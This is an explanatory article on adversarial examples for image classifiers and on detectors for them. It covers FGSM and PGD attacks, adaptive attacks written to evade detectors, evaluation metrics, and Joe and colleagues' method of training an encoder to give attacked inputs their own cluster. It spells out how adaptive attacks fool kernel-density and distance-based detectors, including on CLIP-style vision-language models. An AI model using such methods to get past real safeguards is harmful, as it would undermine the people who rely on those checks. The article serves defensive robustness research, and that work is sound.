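# Separating adversarial and clean features to detect adversarial examples

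## What the detector has to do, and how success is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that somebody has altered slightly so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. The altered image looks the same to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. A network recognised a picture of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after the researchers changed the picture by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

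Defences against such inputs try either to make the network label them correctly or to recognise and reject them. The second approach is called adversarial detection. Many detectors look for signs of tampering in the network's internal features, but they often fail because altered and unaltered inputs have similar features. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) proposes training the network to separate the features of the two kinds of input.

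### Classifiers, encoders and representations

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one of k labels. Most experiments in this field use two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers. MNIST, which is easier to classify, holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

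A neural classifier works in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. It helps to cut the network in two just before its last step. The first part is the encoder H, which turns the input into a vector H(x) of m numbers, the representation of x (many papers say "features"). The second part multiplies that vector by a k × m matrix W to get one score per class, and the softmax function rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

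$$g(x) = W\,H(x), \qquad f_i(x) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest f_i(x). Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that these numbers are very often not probabilities, although people commonly read them that way.

Training minimizes a loss L(f(x), y), which is large when the true label y gets a low score. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log f_y(x). Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. An attacker can use the same algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the input.

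### How large a change counts as small

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly as y. An adversarial example is x + δ, where the change δ makes the classifier give another label and stays within a limit:

$$\text{label}(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific wrong class t that the attacker picked in advance. The limit ε is meant to keep the change small enough that the picture still shows the same thing, and its meaning depends on the norm p. Joe and colleagues used the following limits on CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

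| Norm | What it measures | Limits of Joe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values change, by however much | 20 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 50 |
| L2 | the ordinary (Euclidean) length of δ | 1.0 |
| L-infinity | the largest change to any single value | 0.03 and 0.06 |

The most common limit in the literature is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight of those steps, about 3% of the range. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 may become anything between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208). A value of 252 can rise only to 255, because the result must be a valid image. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, and if every one moves by the full eight steps, δ has an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1.0 would rule out that change but allow the attacker to turn one colour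 value from 0 to 255. A defence that works under one norm may therefore fail under another.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why a 3% change can be enough to fool a classifier. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, εn is about 96, so the output moves by about 96 times m, although no colour value moves by more than about 3%. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

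### Two ways of computing the change: FGSM and PGD

That argument leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Every value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the true label. The targeted version replaces y with the chosen class t and the plus sign with a minus sign, since the attacker now wants a low loss on t. Goodfellow and colleagues used the untargeted version with ε = 0.25 to raise a network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4%.

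Because a network is only roughly linear, the gradient at x becomes a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π brings the result back inside the limit. For the L-infinity norm, it clips each value to within ε of its original value. Suppose ε is 8 and α is 2, on the 0–255 scale, and the gradient stays positive for a value that starts at 120. The first four steps raise the value to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. Some versions of PGD start from x, and others start from a random point within the limit. A targeted PGD attack makes the same two substitutions as targeted FGSM.

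Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps reduce accuracy. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that it ended at nearly the same loss almost every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated points with higher loss, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on a network's true robustness.

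### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a robustness claim should specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because otherwise it is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Here, the goal is a targeted or untargeted error, the capability is the perturbation limit, and the degree of knowledge can vary.

The attacker with the least knowledge has similar training data but no access to the network while he prepares the attack. He trains his own network, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and submits them to the real one. This is a transfer attack, and it works because an input that misleads one network often misleads others.

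An attacker with query access can submit inputs and read the model's outputs. If the outputs include class scores, he can estimate the gradient by adding random noise to the image many times and measuring how the scores change. If he gets only labels, he can start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it step by step towards x, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

White-box attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, have full access to the classifier, including its parameters and gradients. They can be much stronger than transfer attacks. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 7-step PGD cut accuracy to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack used a separately trained copy and 86.0% when it used a copy trained in the ordinary way.

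The strongest attacker has full access to the detector as well and aims to get past both. His attack is adaptive. If s(x) is the detector's score, higher for more suspicious inputs, he can run PGD on a combined objective, in its simplest form

$$L_{\text{adapt}}(x) = L(f(x), y) - s(x)$$

which rises when the classifier errs and when the input looks harmless. The usual labels can mislead at this point. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, sort attackers by what they know of the detector: zero, limited or perfect knowledge. Their zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier's gradients and is simply unaware that a detector exists. A paper can thus report a "white-box" test in which nobody tried to evade the detector.

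Joe and colleagues concede that complete access is unrealistic, but assume it because it tests a defence more thoroughly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a reason from security practice: a defence that relies on secrecy is at risk once the secret is known.

### Rejection, thresholds and scores

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) treats the classifier and detector as one function that returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. In practice, the detector computes a score s(x) and rejects the input x if the score exceeds a threshold. The designer sets the threshold so that the detector rejects a fixed share of clean images, called the false positive rate (FPR). Joe and colleagues set one threshold per class, each at an FPR of 1%.

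Tramèr's definition of success covers the whole system. It handles a test image well if it gives the clean image its correct label and if, for every allowed change, it either gives the correct label or rejects. The share of such images is the robust accuracy with rejection:

$$\Pr\big[\,f(x)=y \ \text{ and } \ f(x')\in\{y,\bot\} \ \text{for all } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x\,\big]$$

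The first condition rules out a detector that achieves perfect safety by rejecting everything.

Joe and colleagues report the attack success ratio (ASR) instead. With the detector's threshold set at p% FPR, ASR-p is the share of images correctly classified and accepted before the attack that the attacker can get misclassified without the detector rejecting them. A lower ASR-p means a better defense.

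An example shows how ASR-1 relates to robust accuracy with rejection. Suppose a classifier labels 840 of 1,000 test images correctly. The detector rejects 1% of these, about 8, and leaves 832. The attacker succeeds on 333 of the 832, so ASR-1 is 0.40. Against this attack, the other 499 satisfy Tramèr's definition, so robust accuracy with rejection is about 50%. Joe and colleagues report the accuracy of 0.84 and the ASR-1 of 0.40 for their detector on CIFAR-10 under untargeted adaptive PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.03.

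The paper describes the ratio's denominator in two ways. Its formula averages over all test images, which would give 0.33 here, while its description of the experiments counts only images that were correctly classified and accepted beforehand. ASR can also make a weak classifier look better than it is. A system that correctly labelled only 500 of the 1,000 images, with the same 1% rejected and an ASR-1 of 0.20, would look twice as good by that measure but protect only 396 images.

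Both measures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the ROC curve) does not. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An adaptive attacker can push the AUC below 0.5, which means that altered images tend to get less suspicious scores than clean ones. Joe and colleagues compute one AUC per class and take a weighted average.

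A detector can have a high AUC and still perform badly at the threshold that matters. Joe and colleagues tested an undefended MNIST classifier, rejecting images whose top class score was low. Against untargeted PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.4, this detector had an AUC of 0.98. The attack succeeded on 56% of images at 2% FPR, but on only 1% at 5% FPR.

Even that 1% is doubtful, because they report the same three numbers at a limit of 1.0, where the attacker may change any value to any other. The attacker could then swap in a clean image of a different digit, which a detector with 5% FPR would normally accept, but the attack missed this option. A measured ASR is a lower bound on what a better attack would achieve, so a low ASR may reflect a weak attack.

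### Why reject at all, and what to compare with

In their 2017 survey of the field, Carlini and Wagner judged that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, so researchers had turned to detecting them instead. Tramèr disputes the view, which he attributes to most researchers, that detection is the easier task. It seems easier because the system may either give the correct label y or reject the input (⊥), whereas a plain classifier must give y.

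One method of correct classification has lasted, and it is the comparison for every detector that follows. Adversarial training attacks the network while it is still learning and adds the altered images to the training data under their true class. An altered truck keeps the label "truck". Cluster separation, by contrast, gives successful attacks a label of their own. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over the network's parameters θ of a maximum over the allowed changes:

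$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its results.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used an early form of adversarial training, with half the loss on clean images and half on FGSM examples, and cut the error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation limits, training on FGSM examples gave no protection against PGD, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes FGSM produces. They used PGD in the inner step instead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

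In 2022 Tramèr called adversarial training the only empirical defence that had held up over time, and put the best CIFAR-10 result without extra data at about 79% for the smaller limit of 4/255. An adversarially trained classifier can also serve as a detector if it rejects inputs whose top class score is low. Joe and colleagues used one this way, which let them compare it with their own method at the same false positive rate.

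## Measuring how far adversarial and clean features overlap

Joe and colleagues concluded from an experiment on MNIST that adversarial and clean representations overlap in an ordinary network. The case for training an encoder to separate them depends on this claim.

### The MNIST experiment

They trained an encoder to turn each image into ten numbers, one per digit. Every digit i had a fixed centre μ_i, a vector with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0 everywhere else (a one-hot vector). The centre for the digit 3, for instance, was (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Training moved each image towards the centre of its own digit by minimizing

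$$\sum_{(x,y)} \lVert H(x) - \mu_y \rVert_2$$

and the classifier gave a new image the label of the nearest centre.

They then attacked this encoder with targeted PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack minimized the distance to the centre of a wrong class instead of the usual classification loss. To turn a 4 into an 8, they searched for the change δ that minimized ‖H(x+δ) − μ_8‖.

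Joe and colleagues plotted the result with t-SNE, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The clean images formed one group per digit. The attacked images formed separate groups, each next to the clean group of its target digit. They had not expected this, because the images in each attacked group started out as nine different digits that do not look like the target. They made similar plots for an ordinary classifier and three existing detectors, and found overlaps in all of them.

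They concluded that a detector cannot identify these images by their distance to the nearest centre. If a clean 8 and an attacked 4 both lie 0.2 from μ_8, any distance threshold accepts both or rejects both.

### How much the plot can prove

The attacked images lie close to the wrong centre because the attack minimized that distance. Any successful attack on this classifier has to bring the representation nearer to a wrong centre than to the right one, so closeness mostly shows that the attack worked. The groups are more informative, but the attack partly produces them too. It moves all images with the target 8 towards the same point, and any two that end up within 0.2 of that point are at most 0.4 apart. However, the attack does not force a gap between the attacked images and the clean 8s.

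Such a gap would weaken the conclusion. Suppose the clean 8s lie 0.2 from the centre μ_8 on one side and the attacked images lie 0.2 from it on the other. Their distances to the centre are the same, but a flat boundary through the centre separates them perfectly. Joe and colleagues write that, with this overlap, hardly any existing detector can work. The plot supports this only for detectors that rely on distance to the centre.

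A t-SNE plot is also weak evidence about distance. The algorithm adjusts its scale around each point, so tight and loose groups come out at similar sizes, and the distance between groups in the plot may not match their distance in the original space. Different settings can merge or split groups. The paper reports no number for the overlap in this experiment.

Two simple measurements would say more. The first is nearest-neighbour agreement. Take equal numbers of clean and attacked images with the same predicted label, find the k nearest neighbours of each in the full representation space, and count how many are of the same kind:

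$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{kNN}(i)} \mathbf{1}[b_j = b_i]$$

Here b_i records whether image i is clean or attacked. A value near 0.5 means the two kinds of image are thoroughly mixed, and a value near 1 means they are separate, wherever the centre is.

The second measure is a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell clean representations from attacked ones while the encoder stays fixed. It should be tested on attacks that were not used in training, since it may otherwise learn patterns specific to one attack. High accuracy would show that the representations contain information that separates the two classes, but it would not show that the probe could withstand an adaptive attack.

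### Three scores for a frozen encoder

Detectors of the kind that Joe and colleagues criticize keep the encoder frozen and compare a new representation z = H(x) with stored representations of clean images, though they differ in exactly what they compare.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used kernel density. If the classifier gives x the label t, the score averages the similarity of z to the training images X_t of that class:

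$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert H(x)-H(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image adds almost its full weight to the density if its representation is very close to that of x, and almost nothing if it is several σ away. The detector rejects x when the density is low.

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance to a class mean μ_c:

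$$M_c(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely clean representations vary in each direction, and its inverse rescales the distance to account for this. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where clean representations have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 1. The score can therefore detect a small shift in a direction where clean representations vary little. The distance reduces to the unscaled distance used in the MNIST experiment when Σ is the identity matrix.

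The third score is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) applied to adversarial examples in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. It estimates how many dimensions the clean data seem to fill around z. If r_1 to r_k are the distances to the k nearest clean representations and r_k is the largest, the estimate is

$$\text{LID}(x) = \left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

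With four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the LID score is about 3.5. With distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, it is about 23. In the second case all the neighbours are almost equally far away, as happens when a point lies outside the region that the data occupy. Doubling every distance leaves the score unchanged, because LID depends only on the ratios between distances. Ma and colleagues computed LID scores at several layers and trained a small classifier on them. Joe and colleagues tested the score alone, but they acknowledge that its inventors meant it to be used with such a classifier.

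### Ten detectors under a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner had already measured the overlap more directly in 2017, when they re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most), two compared distributions, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network.

Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. It uses gradient descent to minimize

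$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \max\!\big(\max_{i\neq t} g_i(x') - g_t(x'),\ -\kappa\big)$$

where g_i is the score of class i before the softmax and c balances the two aims. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling as soon as class t has the highest score, so the altered image ends up only just across the boundary. A larger κ pushes it deeper into the wrong class.

They first ran this attack without trying to evade a detector. Kernel density caught the altered images on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. They compared the density score of each CIFAR-10 test image with that of the closest adversarial example they could find, and the adversarial example scored higher in 80% of cases. By this score, an altered image of a truck was usually more typical of the wrong class than the original was of trucks.

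This is better evidence of overlap than the t-SNE plots, because the attack did not reward closeness to clean images of the target class or movement far past the boundary. The MNIST result complicates the diagnosis of Joe and colleagues. They saw overlap on the same dataset, but density had been enough there to detect images that stopped near the boundary, whereas their own attack pushed images all the way towards a centre. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the attack as well as the encoder, and measuring it with one attack does not show how large it is for others.

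Two of the other detectors resemble the linear probe described above. Li and Li applied PCA to the outputs of inner layers and trained linear classifiers on the results. Their first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without rejecting any clean images. Carlini and Wagner found that, after training on examples from the stronger attack, it caught 62% of that attack's images on MNIST while rejecting 37% of clean images, and 56% on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 40%. Metzen and colleagues attached a small neural network to an inner layer. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but against the stronger attack the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

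In the second round of tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. To evade the kernel density detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added the term max(−log KDE(x′) − τ, 0) to the attack's objective, where τ is the median value of −log KDE on the training images. The term is zero when the altered image has a higher density than half of the training set. The attack succeeded, but the average L2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. An attacker who estimated the density from only 5% of the training data did equally well.

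None of the ten detectors withstood an informed attacker. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most resistant detector on CIFAR-10 switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the predictions agreed. The attacker had to make changes about five times larger to evade it, but people still could not see them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found a real but misleading difference between clean and adversarial MNIST images. The adversarial images had unusually large weights on the later principal components, where clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are nearly always black in clean images and slightly grey in adversarial ones. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, and an attacker can avoid it on MNIST by not changing those components. Any overlap or gap measured only on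 MNIST should be checked on other datasets.

Testing many images at once did not help either. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues proposed using it when one set is known to be clean and the other is either all clean or all adversarial. The test compares the measured difference between the sets with the differences that appear after shuffling images between them. Carlini and Wagner found that it did not detect their attack with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

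### Why the features might overlap: non-robust features

One explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is also non-robust if small changes to the image can reverse that agreement:

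$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs could be such a feature. People do not notice it, but a network trained to predict labels is likely to use it. In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would classify them as another class, labelled them as that class and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network learned to classify ordinary test images well.

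If this is right, an attack that changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" adds patterns that really predict "cat", and the encoder responds to them as it would if they appeared in a real picture of a cat. This would explain why attacked images from many classes end up together near the target class, and why a density score can rate them as normal.

In their listed abstract, Joe and colleagues name non-robust features as the property that adversarial examples share. Their experiments do not test this, because none of them isolates or removes non-robust features. The groups in the t-SNE plots would also appear if the attack drove every image towards the same point.

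Transfer attacks are a better test, because if the attacked images carry real patterns of the target class, a second network should respond to them too. When Joe and colleagues ran such attacks on an undefended classifier, ASR-1 was 0.71 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 on MNIST. So the explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than MNIST, the dataset on which they plotted their clusters. This evidence is still indirect, since an image can fool the second network without landing near a cluster of the target class.

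### GeoDetect: distance scores on vision-language models

Researchers still build detectors on frozen features, and recent work applies them to vision-language models. These models have one encoder for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. CLIP, the best-known example, classifies a picture by finding the nearest of several captions, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a ship".

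In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied four scores to these models: kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, LID, and the average distance to the k nearest clean images (k-NN). They compared each new image with a random batch of clean images (128 for CLIP). For LID, they trained a logistic regression on the scores from several layers, and for the other three, they set a threshold.

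Their reasoning is the opposite of Joe and colleagues'. They observe that clean representations in these models spread mostly along a few main directions and very little along the rest. They argue that an attack pushes an image's representation into those other directions, so it should end up further from a random clean image than the original was. In one CLIP model, they confirmed that the representations of attacked images had more of their length in those directions. But this alone does not guarantee a larger distance. If the clean images lie along a long curve, a point just beside its middle is closer to most of them than a clean image at one end is.

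The derivation assumes an attack that moves the representation as far as possible from the clean ones, relative to how clean images vary. It therefore assumes that adversarial features lie far from clean ones, much as the MNIST experiment was set up to make them close. With changes of up to 8/255 to the image, all four scores reached an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 for a CLIP model, against 0.65 for a score based on the model's confidence. But two of the other models, ALBEF and TCL, also merge the image and text into a joint representation, and attacks on that representation can be much harder to detect from the image encoder's features. The AUC of k-NN fell to 0.52 for ALBEF on ImageNet. For TCL on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, it was 0.33, which means that attacked images were usually closer to the clean batch than clean images were. None of these attacks was designed to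 evade the detector.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack that subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from its main objective. The attacker computes the score using a different batch of clean images than the detector does. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k when the attack changes only the image and targets the image encoder.

| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
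|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

On COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, LID did better, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93 under the same attack, while k-NN fell to between 0.68 and 0.74. The paper describes the method as robust under adaptive attack. That claim is hard to reconcile with the k-NN column, where two of the four values are barely above guessing, or with the 0.32 for LID.

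The remaining high values may partly reflect a weak adaptive attack. When the attacker targeted ALBEF's joint representation on Flickr30k, LID had an AUC of 0.74 under the ordinary attack and 0.90 under the adaptive one. An attacker who knows the detector can still use the ordinary attack, so the adaptive attack should be no easier to detect.

### Response profiles: using many prompts instead of one distance

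In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also keep the model frozen, but they replace the single distance with comparisons between each image and 70 general text prompts. The prompts cover seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They are separate from the class names the model uses for prediction, so an attack that makes a ship look like a truck to the classifier may still leave an odd pattern across these prompts.

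The detector reduces the 70 similarities to 43 numbers. For each category it records four statistics, such as the average and the strongest response, which gives 28. The other 15 include:

- how evenly the responses are spread over the categories;
- whether prompts with similar meanings get similar responses;
- how far the responses in the two strongest categories lie from those of clean images, measured by a squared Mahalanobis distance;
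- how much the responses change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast.

A small neural network learns to separate clean from attacked images using these numbers. It is a nonlinear relative of the linear probe and, like one, needs to be tested on unseen attacks. It was trained on PGD examples and tested on four other attacks, across three datasets and three CLIP-style models, with an AUC of 0.90 to nearly 1.00. The range was similar when it was trained and tested on the same attack (0.91 to nearly 1.00), so the detector had learned more than the traces of PGD.

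The stability of the responses under small changes to the image contributed most to detection. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the category features alone caught 74% of attacked images at 5% FPR. Adding the two stability features raised this to 88%, and the full set reached 93%. The model must process four versions of every image, so detection took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the k-NN score.

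For the adaptive test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated separate attacks against their own detector and against each of the four scores from *GeoDetect*. Averaged over three kinds of attack, their detector had an AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, while the four scores had between 0.66 and 0.69. On STL-10, a similar collection with larger images, their detector had 0.84 and the four scores had between 0.65 and 0.75. Their detector clearly did better than the scores, but well below the values near 0.98 that it reached on ordinary attacks. The paper does not give the objective that the adaptive attack optimized, so it is difficult to judge how strong the attack was. It also reports only AUC for this test, so we don't know how many attacked images would get through at a false positive rate of 1%.

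## Training an encoder to give adversarial examples their own cluster

A detector on a frozen encoder can only use the representations the encoder already produces, so Joe and colleagues train the encoder itself. They had seen attacked MNIST images form clusters close to those of clean images, and reasoned that a network could learn to cluster them elsewhere. Distance to the centre of a clean cluster would then distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

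This does not follow automatically, because those groups came from attacks on the old encoder and an attacker can adapt to the new one. The method therefore generates new attacks against the current encoder at every training step.

### Where the centres go

The encoder H turns an image into m numbers, where m is a multiple of the number of classes k. Joe and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a Wide ResNet, a larger standard image network, for CIFAR-10. They model the representations z = H(x) as a Gaussian mixture, with one round cloud of points per class:

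$$p(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{k}\,N(z;\mu_i,I), \qquad N(z;\mu_i,I) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}}\,e^{-\frac12\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert^2}$$

The factor is 1/k because all classes are assumed to be equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10 and roughly true of MNIST. The covariance matrix is the identity I, so the m numbers vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The Gaussians here are fixed in advance and the encoder is trained to match them, whereas the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues fits a Gaussian to each class in the output of an already trained encoder.

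The clean classes are labelled 0 to k − 1, and each gets its own block of l = m/k coordinates. The block of class y starts at coordinate yl, counting from 0. The centre of class y is M throughout its block and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, m = 6 and M = 5, the centres are (5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5). The one-hot centres of the MNIST experiment are the special case m = k and M = 1. Adversarial examples get the extra label k, and their centre μ_k is the origin.

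The distances follow directly. Two class centres differ by M in 2l coordinates, while a class centre differs from the origin by M in only l:

$$\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert_2 = \sqrt{2l\,M^2} = M\sqrt{2l}, \qquad \lVert\mu_a-\mu_k\rVert_2 = \sqrt{l\,M^2} = M\sqrt{l}$$

The adversarial centre, at the origin, is equally far from every class centre, and the class centres are √2 times farther from each other than from it. It does not lie between any two class centres, so a representation that moves in a straight line from one to another does not pass through it. The representation is closest to the origin halfway, at a distance of M√(l/2).

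Joe and colleagues say they chose the centres to keep the Bayes error, the error of the best possible classifier, low. For two equally common clouds at distance d, this error is Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one-hot centres, the error would be 24% between two classes and 31% between a class and the adversarial cluster, if the clouds really had a variance of 1. With l = 2 and M = 4, these figures fall to about 0.003% and 0.2%. The paper's account of the model and its training gives no values for M or l, so anyone who implements the method has to choose them.

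### One distance for both decisions

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class y for a representation z:

$$p(y\mid z) = \frac{p(z\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(z)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, and so is p(y) = 1/k. The most probable class is therefore the one with the largest p(z | y) = N(z; μ_y, I). This density falls as z moves away from μ_y, so the rule reduces to picking the nearest centre:

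$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y}\lVert H(x)-\mu_y\rVert_2$$

The block structure makes this even simpler. Write S_y for the sum of the l coordinates in the block of class y. Then

$$\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2M\,S_y + l M^2$$

and only the middle term differs between classes. The predicted class is the one whose block has the largest sum. This is an ordinary linear last layer W H(x), except that the designer fixes W and training leaves it alone.

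The detector then rejects the image if its distance to the centre of its predicted class exceeds that class's threshold τ, which is set to give a 1% false positive rate. For 1,000 clean images of ships, τ would fall between the tenth and eleventh largest distances to the ship centre.

The method uses the adversarial centre only during training, not in either decision. The detector rejects an image at the origin because it is far from every class, and would reject an image in an empty region of the space for the same reason.

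### A training step

Each training step begins with a PGD attack on the current encoder. As in the MNIST experiment, the attack starts from the clean image and lowers the distance to a wrong centre, but here it switches to the nearest wrong centre at every PGD step. The attack needs no separate term for the detector because the same distance determines both the label and whether the input is rejected. Lowering it helps the attacker get a wrong label and avoid rejection.

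An attack succeeds if the altered image ends up within τ_j of the centre of some wrong class j; otherwise it fails. The outcome determines the image's label for the update.

| Image | Label for the update | Where training pulls it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image of class y | y | the centre of class y |
| Altered image, attack succeeded | k | the origin |
| Altered image, attack failed | y | the centre of class y |

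Joe and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failed attacks with their true class. The representations of these images are not close to any cluster and do not form one of their own, so adding them to the adversarial cluster would make it harder to learn. Pulling them back to their true class also makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes in the input. One can add that many failed attacks are almost identical to their clean originals, both as images and as representations, so sending one to the origin and the other to a class centre would give the encoder nearly incompatible training targets.

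The rule for failed attacks is adversarial training with a distance as its loss. Applying it to successful attacks too would reduce the whole method to adversarial training, and Joe and colleagues trained such a version for comparison. Adversarial training tries to keep the change δ from affecting the encoder's output, whereas the rule for successful attacks separates the clusters by requiring δ to move the output by M√l.

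The last ingredient is the balance between the groups. Call the set of successful attacks D_S, the set of failed ones D_F and the set of clean images D. Suppose a batch has 100 clean images, and 4 of the 100 attacks on them succeed. In a plain average, those 4 images would make up 2% of the loss, and the encoder could do well while ignoring them. Joe and colleagues therefore average the two groups separately and add the results:

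$$L_{\text{fix}} = \frac{1}{|D_S|}\sum_{(x,k)\in D_S}\ell(x,k)\;+\;\frac{1}{|D_F\cup D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_F\cup D}\ell(x,y)$$

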